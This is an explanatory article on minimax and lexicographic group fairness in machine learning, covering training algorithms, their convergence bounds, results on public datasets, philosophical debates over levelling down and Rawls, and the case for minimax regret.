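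Small estimation errors can change the solution substantially. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* gives an example with two models and three groups. With one choice of numbers, the first model's errors are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second model's are 0.502, 0 and 0.5. Only the first model is minimax, so it is also the lexicographic solution. If the developer overestimates the minimax value by 0.001, an even mixture of the two models, with errors of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25, becomes acceptable. The mixture is then selected because it has the lowest second-highest error of the acceptable models. This halves the second group's error and raises the third group's from 0 to 0.25.

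Abernethy and colleagues show that for mixtures of finitely many models, the problem disappears once the tolerance is small enough, though how small depends on the data. In this example, a tolerance of 0.0001 limits the second model to 5% of the mixture, which keeps the third group's error at 0.025. A developer with a few hundred records per group cannot estimate errors that precisely. The 2021 paper therefore adopts a looser definition that accepts a model if it is nearly lexicographic for *some* small slack in the earlier steps.

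Computing the solution requires reformulating the limit on the second-highest error, because two models can each meet that limit while a mixture of them exceeds it. For example, a model with errors 0.5 and 0 and a model with errors 0 and 0.5 both have a second-highest error of 0, but an even mixture of them has a second-highest error of 0.25. The algorithm in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* instead limits the sum of the errors in every pair of groups, then in every set of three, and so on. If two models meet these limits, any mixture of them does too.

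### Training as a game

MinimaxFair, the algorithm in the 2020 paper, finds a minimax model through a repeated game between a learner, which trains models, and a regulator, which sets how much each group's errors count.

1. Each group $k$ starts with a weight $\lambda_k$ equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner trains the model $h_t$ with the lowest weighted error, $\sum_k \lambda_k\,\mathrm{err}_k(h)$. In the first round this is ordinary training.
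3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\mathrm{err}_k(h_t))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Groups with high errors gain weight relative to the others.
4. After $T$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, the algorithm returns an even mixture of all $T$ models.

The learner needs only a standard training routine that accepts weighted examples. The groups may overlap, as groups defined by race and by sex do, and the finished model does not need anyone's group as an input.

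With the models $f$ and $g$ from the first table, the learner chooses $f$ as long as C's weight exceeds D's. If the step size is 1, D's weight overtakes C's after five rounds, and the learner switches to $g$. Two rounds later, C's weight is ahead again. The learner then repeats a cycle of one round of $f$ and three of $g$, the proportions of the minimax mixture. After 100 rounds, it has chosen $f$ 29 times and $g$ 71 times, so the averaged model has errors of 0.242 on C and 0.258 on D. These still differ from 0.25 because of the early rounds, when D's weight was below C's.

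The proof that this works in general combines two facts. First, in every round the learner could have chosen a minimax model, whose weighted average error is at most $v$ under any weights that sum to 1. The learner's weighted error is therefore never above $v$. Second, exponential weights have a known guarantee, which bounds how far the regulator's weighted average can fall below the average error of any single group. Writing $w_k^t$ for the weights in round $t$, rescaled to sum to 1, and $K$ for the number of groups,

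$$\max_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{err}_k(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k w_k^t\,\mathrm{err}_k(h_t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}} \;\le\; v + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$

The left-hand side is the averaged model's largest group error. To bring it within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value, the game needs

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, or 278 for four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Twice as many groups would need only 416 rounds, but half the tolerance needs four times as many. The matching step size is $\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, about 0.2 here, which the paper prints without the square root. The count also assumes that all groups start with equal weights. If they start at their population shares, as in step 1, the logarithm of one over the smallest share replaces $\ln K$, which gives 600 rounds when the smallest group is 5% of the population.

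### What the average guarantees

The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, and every model in it may fall far short of that guarantee. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme example. With ten groups, the mixture contains ten models, each of which is wrong about everyone in a different group and right about everyone else. If the developer draws a new model at random for each person, every group has an error of 0.10. But if the developer draws one model and uses it for everybody, one group gets only wrong predictions. Drawing a new model for each person avoids this, but two people with identical records may then receive different predictions.

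Larsen and colleagues prove that no efficient method can, in general, turn the mixture into one fixed model with the same guarantee, assuming that the hardest problems in the class NP have no efficient randomised solution. This conversion becomes feasible when people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. Groups A and B don't meet this condition, because their chances at $x=0$ are 0.1 and 0.3. The condition holds automatically if the features include the group and nobody belongs to two groups.

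Other algorithms return a single model. Martinez and colleagues' method, APStar, also reweights the groups and retrains, but it moves weight towards the groups whose errors are at or above the lowest worst-group error so far, and it keeps the best model it finds. In their simulations it needed fewer rounds than multiplicative weights, the family of methods that includes MinimaxFair. They have no proof that it always converges, and it depends on the class containing a suitable single model. If the class contained only $f$ and $g$, no weighting of the groups would produce an error of 0.25 on both groups. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) uses Diana and colleagues' problem, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate, to compare newer solvers. Some of these solvers have guarantees for the last model as well as for the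 average.

### Accepting a slightly higher worst error

A developer may not want the lowest possible worst error at any price. Diana and colleagues' relaxed version sets a ceiling $\gamma$ on every group's error and looks for the lowest overall error beneath it:

$$\min_h\ \mathrm{err}(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{err}_k(h) \le \gamma \ \text{ for every group } k.$$

For C and D, a ceiling of 0.25 on each group's error leaves only the minimax mixture, with an overall error of 0.25. Raising the ceiling to 0.30 allows an even mixture of $f$ and $g$, with group errors of 0.20 and 0.30 and an overall error of 0.22. Minimax regret, which measures how far each group's error is from its own optimum, leads to the same even mixture. At a ceiling of 0.40, the solution is the model from ordinary training, with an overall error of 0.16.

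The algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, is a similar game, but each group's mistakes count in proportion to its population share plus an extra weight, which starts at zero. After each round, the regulator raises a group's extra weight if its error was above $\gamma$ and lowers it, though never below zero, if its error was below $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ equals the minimax value, the result is the minimax model with the lowest overall error.

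The proven bound on the number of rounds is far worse than MinimaxFair's:

$$T = \frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + 2K\right)^2.$$

For four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this comes to more than 16 million rounds, each of which trains a model. A developer who runs the algorithm for a few thousand rounds is relying on it to do much better than its guarantee.

### Tests on real data

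Diana and colleagues tested both algorithms on five public datasets and compared the minimax models with those from an existing algorithm for equalizing errors. They report errors on the training data, so the results show whether the algorithms work as the theory predicts but are weaker evidence about new people. In a later version of the paper, they prove that the difference between training error and error on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, so it is largest for small groups.

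The paper groups the 1,594 American communities in the Communities and Crime dataset by their largest racial group. A linear regression predicts each community's rate of violent crime, and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual rates. For squared error, training can find the exact best model under any set of non-negative weights, so the theory applies in full. The paper reports a starting error of 0.3 for communities where black residents are the largest group and 0.005 for those where white residents are. After many rounds, the largest group error was slightly under 0.02. Three groups had almost the same error, and the white communities' error was slightly lower.

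The 0.3 is probably a misprint. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* page, all numeric data lie between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 for every community would give a squared error of at most 0.25, and a fitted regression is unlikely to do worse. If the true figure was 0.03, the worst-off group's error fell by about a third, not by a factor of fifteen. The error for white communities rose nearly fourfold. The bound on the number of rounds is also of little use for errors this small. A result within 0.05 of the minimax value would mean nothing here, and guaranteeing one within 0.001 takes about 693,000 rounds.

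The Bike dataset contains hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, grouped by season. Predicting winter rentals badly is not an injustice, but the dataset allows an unusually clear comparison of the two rules. Moving from the minimax model to the equal-error model raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value and left those for spring and summer unchanged. The domination proof implies this pattern when both algorithms work properly.

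For yes/no predictions, training can rarely find the best model, so developers use a smoother substitute for the error rate, such as the log-loss of logistic regression, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The convergence proof then no longer covers the error rate. On the smallest dataset, with 395 Portuguese students, relaxing the ceiling often lowered both the overall error and the largest group error. If training had found the best model each time, the largest group error would have risen as the overall error fell.

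Equal-error training also limits which learning methods can be used. To raise a well-predicted group's error, the algorithm sometimes has to give that group's mistakes a negative weight, so that making them improves the training score. Logistic regression can't use negative weights, so Diana and colleagues used a substitute that fits one linear regression to the penalty for each possible answer and picks the answer with the lower predicted penalty. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, with 12 occupations as groups, the minimax model using logistic regression had group errors ranging from 0.07 to 0.22, while the equal-error model had an error of about 0.29 in every group. But the minimax model also had an error of about 0.29 in every group when it used the substitute, so its advantage came almost entirely from the better training method rather than the fairness rule.

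The COMPAS test used 4,904 defendants grouped by race and sex. The minimax model dominated the equal-error model with either training method, though by a smaller margin than on the bank data. Because the features included group membership, a developer could have equalized error by worsening the minimax model's predictions for only the better-off groups. Any extra error for the worst-off group under an equal-error model would therefore come from the training method, not from requiring equal error.

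### Minimising false positives

Much of the argument about COMPAS concerns false positives. The minimax rule needs a change before it can be applied to them, because a model that predicted "will not reoffend" for everybody would have no false positives and so satisfy the rule, but would be useless to a court.

The relaxed version sets a ceiling on each group's false positive rate and minimises overall error subject to that ceiling. Diana and colleagues traced the trade-off between the ceiling and overall error on the COMPAS data.

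| Model | Largest false positive rate of any group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | about 0.37 | not stated |
| Ceiling of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Ceiling of zero | 0 | 0.44 |

The error of 0.44 is about what a model would get by predicting that no one reoffends, since about 45% of the defendants in ProPublica's sample did. A ceiling of 0.05 removes most false positives but improves on that constant prediction by only five percentage points, so the model must be missing most of the people who go on to reoffend. The curve shows the available options, but whether this one is acceptable depends on how a court weighs a needless detention against a missed reoffender.

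Martinez and colleagues avoided the problem differently in a test that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they survived. The error is therefore the false positive rate in groups of survivors and the false negative rate in groups of patients who died. A constant prediction is wrong about everyone in half of the groups, so minimising the largest error is no longer trivial.

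| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equality | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Ordinary training did well on average because most patients survive, but it missed most deaths. The minimax model raised the worst group's accuracy from 19.0% to 72.6% but lowered average accuracy by 13 points. The adjustment towards equality lowered average accuracy by nearly four more points and did not raise the worst group's accuracy.

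### When minimax and equality agree

The minimax model has equal errors for C and D but not for A and B. Group B is already at its group optimum of 0.30, while D's error is above its optimum of 0.20 and could still be lowered by raising C's.

This holds generally for classes that include mixtures. Suppose that under a minimax model one group alone has the largest error, and that another model in the class has a lower error on that group. Mixing in a small enough share of the other model lowers that group's error while keeping every other group's error below it. The mixture then has a smaller largest error than the minimax model, which is impossible. So either at least two groups share the largest error, or the worst-off group already has the lowest error that any model in the class can give it. Diana and colleagues write that minimax solutions "will always equalize the error of at least two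 groups", which overlooks the second possibility.

With only two groups, the minimax model therefore has equal errors unless the worse-off group is at its optimum. With more groups, the better-off ones may stay below the minimax value, as the white communities did. Martinez and colleagues prove that minimax fairness and equal error rates still lead to the same model whenever some equal-error model is undominated, because a model with a smaller largest error would be better for every group and so would dominate it. Narrowing the gap between the largest and smallest errors can, however, hurt the worst-off group. For example, moving from errors of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10 to errors of 0.32, 0.22 and 0.20 shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.12 but raises the largest error.

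If the model takes each person's group as an input and the model class is rich enough, every group can reach its lowest achievable error at the same time. Requiring equal error rates then raises the error of at least one group above that minimum, unless the minimum is the same for every group.

The two criteria agree more often when a decision maker has a fixed number of places to hand out, such as specialist appointments. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, measure a group's benefit by its true positives, meaning the share of its members who both need a place and get one. The counterpart of the minimax rule, max-min fairness, makes the smallest group benefit as large as possible. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that it selects the best allocation that satisfies equal opportunity if three conditions hold: the groups have equal base rates, more places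 would always help each group, and the decision maker may treat the groups differently. Under these conditions, the decision maker can close any gap in benefit by moving places from a better-off group to a worse-off one.

Groups A and B fit these conditions. Suppose a clinic has 300 appointments for 1,000 people in each group, and a positive outcome means having a disease. Among people with $x=1$, 90% of those in A and 70% of those in B have the disease. The clinic would find the most cases, 270, by giving every appointment to A. Both fairness rules give about 131 appointments to A and 169 to B, which finds 118 cases in each group and 236 in all. The group with less informative records gets more appointments because each one finds fewer cases there. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that when one group's records are almost useless, this can send nearly all the appointments to people who do not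 need them.

The two rules also give different results when base rates differ. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in one group have the disease and 200 of 1,000 in another, and the clinic can find 200 cases in total however it divides the appointments. Under max-min fairness, the clinic finds 100 cases in each group, a quarter of the cases in the first and half of those in the second. Under equal opportunity, it finds a third of the cases in each group, or about 133 and 67.

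## Is it ever right to equalise by making predictions worse?

Sometimes a developer can equalise error rates only by adding mistakes for the better-predicted group. In the example of groups A and B, that meant raising A's error from 0.10 to 0.30 while B's stayed at 0.30. Philosophers have long argued about similar choices, usually involving people's wellbeing rather than error rates.

### Parfit's objection

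In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) examines telic egalitarianism, the belief that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Anyone who holds this belief must think that removing an inequality is in one way good, however it happens. On this view, it would be in one way good if a disaster brought the better-off down to everyone else's level, even if it helped nobody. Blinding the sighted would also be in one way an improvement, even though it would do nothing for the blind. Parfit calls the objection to these implications the Levelling Down Objection.

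Egalitarians can reply that they would never blind anyone, because they also care about how well off people are. But the objection is that they must still think the blinding is good in one way, when there seems to be nothing good about it. Parfit (2012) adds that a theory may reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

Two positions avoid the objection. Deontic egalitarians object to unjust treatment, not to inequality as such, so they can hold that worse-off people have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. The Priority View leaves out equality and gives benefits more weight the worse off their recipients are. Only a person's absolute level matters, just as people at high altitudes struggle to breathe whether or not anyone lives below them. On this view, a loss to the better-off that helps nobody is not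 good in any respect. Parfit thinks the objection has "great force" but is not decisive.

### What fairness software does

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to predictive models in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Most fairness methods measure only the gap between groups, so a developer gets the same credit for closing it by making results worse for the better-served group as by improving them for the worse-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on American census records, requiring equal selection rates, then equal true positive rates, then equal true negative rates. Each time, the rate rose for the worse-served group and fell for the better-served group. An example from IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, showed the same pattern.

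This is not yet levelling down in Parfit's sense, because one group gained, and Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that these runs don't show whether the other group's loss was necessary. In another of their experiments on the census records, the standard method used a separate cutoff for each sex and equalised selection rates by raising the women's rate and lowering the men's, which also made the model less accurate for men. They then raised the women's rate to the same level but left the men's cutoff alone. Women did as well as under the standard method and men lost nothing, so the men's loss had been unnecessary. The result comes from training data and assumes the decision maker can select as many people as it likes. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could not raise one group's rate without lowering the other's.

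Equalising error rates while keeping accuracy as high as possible can change predictions in every group. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these. Changing a few in each group therefore reduces accuracy less than closing the whole gap by changing only one group's predictions.

Other methods do worse. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that penalising group disparities during training produced Pareto-dominated models in three classification tasks. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss work by Zietlow and colleagues, who reported that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in recall (the true positive rate) by lowering average recall for every group.

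Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. A developer chooses a floor, such as a recall of 70%, and requires every group to reach it. Lowering a group's recall never helps to meet such a constraint. However, for the same gap between groups, the resulting model is typically less accurate than one that levels down.

### Better in one respect?

A hospital and a court make useful tests of the egalitarian replies. The hospital, adapted from Mittelstadt and colleagues, uses a model to predict lung cancer. Suppose that out of 1,000 future cases in each group, the model flags 800 among white patients and 600 among Black patients. By flagging more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, the hospital finds 700 of their cases, at the price of some needless scans. It considers any further scans too expensive. It can still equalise recall by ignoring 100 white patients whom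 it would have flagged, and nobody gains from their missed cancers. (If the hospital spent the scans it saved on Black patients, this would be redistribution and not levelling down.)

The court uses a model to decide on bail, and detains everyone it predicts will be rearrested. Groups A and B are as before, with 1,000 defendants each. The court detains 50 people in A and 150 in B who would not have been rearrested. If it equalises the error rates by reversing some of the predictions for A, it detains 100 more such people in A and releases 100 more who go on to be rearrested, without helping anyone in B.

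In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts a conclusion that others find absurd, that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He accepts it because he thinks it unfair when people have worse lives than others without having done anything to deserve it. He still considers the world where everyone is blind much worse overall, writing, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) attributes a similar view to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, for whom equality describes what justice is before any compromise with other values.

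Temkin traces the objection's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He replies that many people would think it bad if the wicked fared better than saints, even if this were bad for nobody. He also argues, following Ingmar Persson, that supporters of the Priority View cannot consistently use the Slogan, because they too judge outcomes by something other than how much people benefit. They think that a benefit of a given size improves the world more if it goes to someone worse off, although the recipient gains no more from it.

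Temkin's defence may succeed as a claim about value, but it does not show that either the hospital or the court should use the levelled-down model. The hospital would have to weigh a gain in fairness against 100 missed cancers, and the court would have to weigh one against 100 needless detentions and 100 further rearrests. A pluralist like Temkin can agree that these harms outweigh the gain.

Even the gain in fairness is doubtful. Blinding the sighted would leave everyone in the same condition, but degrading a model gives more people wrong predictions. The hospital misses 500 of the 2,000 cancers before levelling down and 600 afterwards. This equalises the two groups' rates but increases inequality between individual patients, because more of them now fare worse than the majority, whose cancers are still found. An egalitarian would see this as an improvement only if they cared about equal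 risks or equal group averages, and not just about how people end up.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) takes a stricter view and finds no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need more prediction errors than others. The Black patients in the example don't deserve or need more errors, but that doesn't mean any white patient deserves a missed cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise the argument for ignoring that harm.

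### Standing and shared burdens

Relational egalitarians value equality for its effect on relations between people, such as whether everyone can take part in society without stigma or servility. Levelling down can help or hurt these relations, depending on what it expresses. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had the same access to public pools, but the city had shown that it preferred having no pools to sharing them. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who discuss both cases, note that the county meant the measure to be temporary and to help extend marriage to more people.

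A hospital that permanently ignored some white patients' cancers would be closer to Jackson. Black patients would receive no better care, and would learn that the hospital preferred this to paying for more scans. Holding back a model until it worked for everyone would be closer to Benton County, and might put pressure on its developer, as in the incentive argument for equal error rates. But some patients would have cancers missed during the delay that the model could have found, so the delay would have to be short and likely to work.

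In the court's case, it also matters that the state imposes detention by force and for other people's benefit. No group should have to bear more than its share of such a burden, and a majority that shares it has a reason to keep it light. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a British law that allowed the government to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism. The House of Lords ruled against it in 2004 because citizens were equally capable of terrorism. The government responded with powers that covered citizens too, so it no longer singled out foreign suspects, but it restricted more people's liberty.

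This argument does not apply to the hospital, since a missed cancer is not a sacrifice for public safety. It does apply to bail, where harmless defendants in B are three times as likely as those in A to be detained for the public's safety. But detaining more harmless people in A would not reduce B's burden and would make the public less safe.

The court could equalise false positives in a better way by acting on only a random third of the positive predictions for B, which would spare 100 harmless people in B from detention. Total mistakes in B would rise, so by the usual measure the predictions would be worse. But the added mistakes would be releases, which don't harm the defendants. They would harm victims of crime, many of whom may also belong to B. A court that considers needless detention far worse than a missed rearrest could reasonably accept that. This is the most plausible case for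 equalising by making predictions worse, and Parfit's objection doesn't apply to it because the harmless defendants in B gain.

### Does Rawls support the minimax rule?

Once a developer excludes dominated models, minimax fairness never levels down. It can still greatly increase one group's error to reduce another's, as the minimax mixture of models $f$ and $g$ did to group C. Its defenders often appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that this principle concerns how well off the worst-off are in absolute terms, not the gap between groups. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) applies such ideas to prediction by treating accuracy as utility, and defines a "Rawls error rate".

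Rawls was inconsistent about cases where the worst-off cannot gain. Parfit finds three answers in Rawls's work to whether one person should be better off if this makes no difference to the other. They correspond to three attitudes towards the choice between a model with error rates of 0.10 for one group and 0.30 for the other, and a model with an error rate of 0.30 for both.

| Rawls's remark | What it implies for A and B |
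|---|---|
| Prefer equality unless both people can gain | Choose 0.30 for both |
| Only the worse-off person's level counts | Either model will do, as under the bare minimax definition |
| The principle is compatible with efficiency | Choose 0.10 and 0.30 |

Parfit argues that the last is Rawls's real view. Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and such people would have no reason to refuse a gain that made nobody worse off, since they might be the ones to receive it. The lexical version of the difference principle therefore helps the worst-off first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Philosophers and economists call this ordering leximin, and lexicographic fairness applies it to group errors. Looking beyond the worst-off also matters in practice. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that comparing search systems in a 2021 competition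 only by their worst result left 83% of the entries tied.

The argument from ignorance of one's place is harder to apply to prediction. Someone who knew only the sizes of C and D would face a 16% chance of a mistake under $f$ and 25% under the mixture. If all mistakes were equally bad, that person would choose $f$, the model that ordinary training produces. Rawls avoids this result by assuming that people don't know the odds and that their whole lives depend on the choice. A developer usually knows the odds, and often much less is at stake.

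Rawls also meant his principle to govern the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) argues that its bearing on something as specific as recidivism prediction is unclear. Rawls ranks the principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) notes that machine-learning researchers skip. The priority of liberty matters in a bail decision, where the defendant's liberty is at stake. Rawls also ranks social positions by primary goods over a whole life, such as income, opportunities and the bases of self-respect. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* holds that concern for the worst-off should guide decisions about benefits and harms, whoever makes them. Even if that is right, it supports a rule about people's welfare, which error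 rates don't measure.

### Badly predicted or badly off?

Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish the group with the highest error from the group that is worst off. They observe that these are often the same group, because models tend to perform poorly for historically disadvantaged groups. When they are different groups, minimax fairness can make predictions worse for a disadvantaged group to improve them for a better-off one.

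Suppose the models for C and D determine who gets help with rent, and a mistake lowers a person's wellbeing by 10 points on some scale in either group. The table compares the three options by the largest group error and by the average wellbeing of the worse-off group.

| What the rule compares | $f$ | Mixture | $g$ | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group error | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Mixture |
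| Lowest wellbeing, if C starts at 20 and D at 60 | 19 | 17.5 | 17 | $f$ |
| Lowest wellbeing, if C starts at 60 and D at 20 | 16 | 17.5 | 18 | $g$ |

If C is the poor group, a concern for the worst-off favours ordinary training. If D is the poor group, the same concern favours $g$ over the minimax mixture, because $g$ gives D a lower error. Minimising the largest error is guaranteed to agree with maximising the lowest wellbeing only if the groups start equally well off and a mistake harms them equally.

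Poor prediction can even protect people from being jailed. If the court knew each defendant's group and detained only those with at least an 80% risk of rearrest, it would detain half of A, including 50 harmless people. It would detain nobody in B, where no one's estimated risk exceeds 70%, even though B's error would be 0.50 and A's 0.10.

A defender of minimax can answer by changing what the rule measures. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) ask a decision maker to specify how much each kind of decision helps or harms people, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim to the benefit, and what pattern of justice the distribution should follow. The pattern may be equality, maximin (making the worst-off group's expected utility as large as possible), priority for the worse-off, or sufficiency, where every group must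 reach some threshold. Minimum rate constraints have the form of a sufficiency rule.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, illustrates the approach with a drug that improves the last year of life for cancer patients but gives some of them severe side effects. Measured in years of healthy life, an untreated patient loses 0.4, a patient treated without side effects loses nothing, and a patient with side effects loses 0.8. If $p$ is the chance of avoiding side effects, treatment helps on average when

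$$-0.8\,(1-p) \ge -0.4, \quad\text{that is, when } p \ge 0.5.$$

The hospital treats patients above that level, and fewer minority patients qualify. Equal treatment rates would require it to treat minority patients who should expect to be harmed, refuse majority patients who should expect to gain, or both. A minority patient with $p=0.3$ would lose 0.16 of a year on average if treated, and a majority patient with $p=0.8$ would lose 0.24 if refused. Maximin requires neither. This example is easy, though, because treating exactly the patients who stand to benefit is best for both groups, so maximin involves no trade-off between them.

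Where there is a trade-off, maximin gives the worst-off group absolute priority. Parfit finds that too extreme for anyone who does not value equality itself, because it lets a tiny benefit to the worst-off outweigh a far greater one to others. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes maximin as the limit of the Priority View, with an infinite weight on the worst-off group. A decision maker could use a finite weight instead. If D is the worse-off group, moving from $f$ to the mixture prevents 30 mistakes in D and adds 120 in C, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake in D counts more than four times as much as one in C.

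Baumann and colleagues' formula for priority can hide this threshold because it ignores the groups' sizes. It multiplies the worst-off group's average utility by a weight $k$ greater than 1 and adds the other group's average. The move lowers D's average error by 0.15 and raises C's by the same amount. If mistakes are the only harm, the formula therefore favors the move for any $k$ above 1, even though C has four times as many members.

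Such rules also depend on numbers that are harder to obtain than error rates. If side effects take away 1.2 healthy years instead of the 0.8 that Baumann assumes, treatment helps only when $p$ is at least two thirds. The hospital's cutoff of one half would then harm some treated patients in both groups, even though its error rates would be the same.

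## Should a group be judged by its error or by its distance from its own optimum?

Minimax group fairness gives priority to the group with the highest error, whatever the reason for that error. Sometimes the model fits the group worse than it could, and retraining helps. But if the group's outcomes are hard to predict from the available features, following the rule may make predictions much worse for everyone else while barely improving them for that group. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each group's error with the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve on that group.

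### One prediction for two groups

Suppose a model has no features and must predict the same number, $c$, for everybody. In group 1 the outcome is always 0.1. In group 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like the toss of a fair coin. The average squared differences between prediction and outcome are

$$\mathrm{err}_1(c) = (c-0.1)^2, \qquad \mathrm{err}_2(c) = \tfrac12 c^2 + \tfrac12 (1-c)^2 = (c-0.5)^2 + 0.25.$$

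Group 1's lowest achievable error is 0, at $c=0.1$, and group 2's is 0.25, at $c=0.5$. No choice of $c$ can remove the 0.25, because it comes from the randomness of the coin.

| Rule | $c$ | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 0.6125 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.013 |
| Minimax | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

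The groups have equal errors only when the constant prediction $c$ is 0.6125. That is above both groups' average outcomes, so lowering $c$ to 0.5 would reduce both groups' errors. The minimax rule sets $c$ to 0.5. Group 2 has the higher error at every $c$ below 0.6125, so the rule minimises group 2's error regardless of the effect on group 1's. It requires moving from 0.49 to 0.50, for example, even though this lowers group 2's error by only 0.0001 and raises group 1's by 0.0079, which is 79 times as much.

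The same thing happens in the training game behind MinimaxFair. Whatever weights the regulator sets, the learner's best response is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.5. Everywhere in that range, group 2's error is at least 0.09 higher than group 1's, so the regulator moves weight to group 2 in every round until group 1 has almost none.

For minimax regret, the regulator in this game updates the weights using excess errors instead of total errors. The excess errors are $(c-0.1)^2$ and $(c-0.5)^2$, which are equal at $c=0.3$, where each group has half the weight. The developer has to know each group's optimum or estimate it during training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate it by training a separate model for each group alongside the shared one.

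The coin's randomness causes the whole disagreement. If group 2's outcome were always exactly 0.5, the best prediction for group 2 would not change, but the minimax rule would now choose 0.3, as minimax regret does in both cases. A developer can control only how far the prediction is from a group's average outcome, not how much outcomes vary around that average. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) identifies the same variance term in medical and social experiments run at several sites, and warns that under the minimax rule a few noisy sites can dominate the estimate for everyone.

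If the groups are equally large, ordinary training also predicts 0.3, the overall average. But that average depends on group sizes. If 90% of people were in group 1, ordinary training would predict 0.14, giving group 1 an excess error of 0.002 and group 2 an excess error of 0.130. The minimax regret prediction would still be 0.3.

### How far apart the rules can be

Agarwal and Zhang use these two groups to prove that a model with the lowest worst-group error can have a large excess error. They allow only two predictions, 0.3 and 0.6.

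| Prediction | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The minimax rule selects 0.6, because its largest error is 0.26 and not 0.29. This lowers group 2's error by a tenth and multiplies group 1's by six. The largest excess error is 0.21, compared with 0.03 under minimax regret. (With only these two predictions available, the optima are 0.04 and 0.26.)

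The figures 0.21 and 0.03 show how much excess error the minimax rule can give a predictable group when another group is noisy. They aren't evidence that minimax regret is fairer, since it has the lowest worst excess error by definition. Agarwal and Zhang also find a statistical advantage for minimax regret. With squared loss and a convex model class, their bound on the excess error due to limited data is inversely proportional to the number of examples. The gap between a minimax model's worst-group error and its minimum shrinks no faster than one over the square root of that number. Four times as much data therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, but cuts the minimax model's gap to a half at best.

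### When the minimax rule chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example for the other side, in which three models are available for two groups. In the paper, the third model's error on group 1 is 0.5 plus a tiny amount, which is 0.01 in the table.

| Model | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| $h_2$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
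| $h_3$ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

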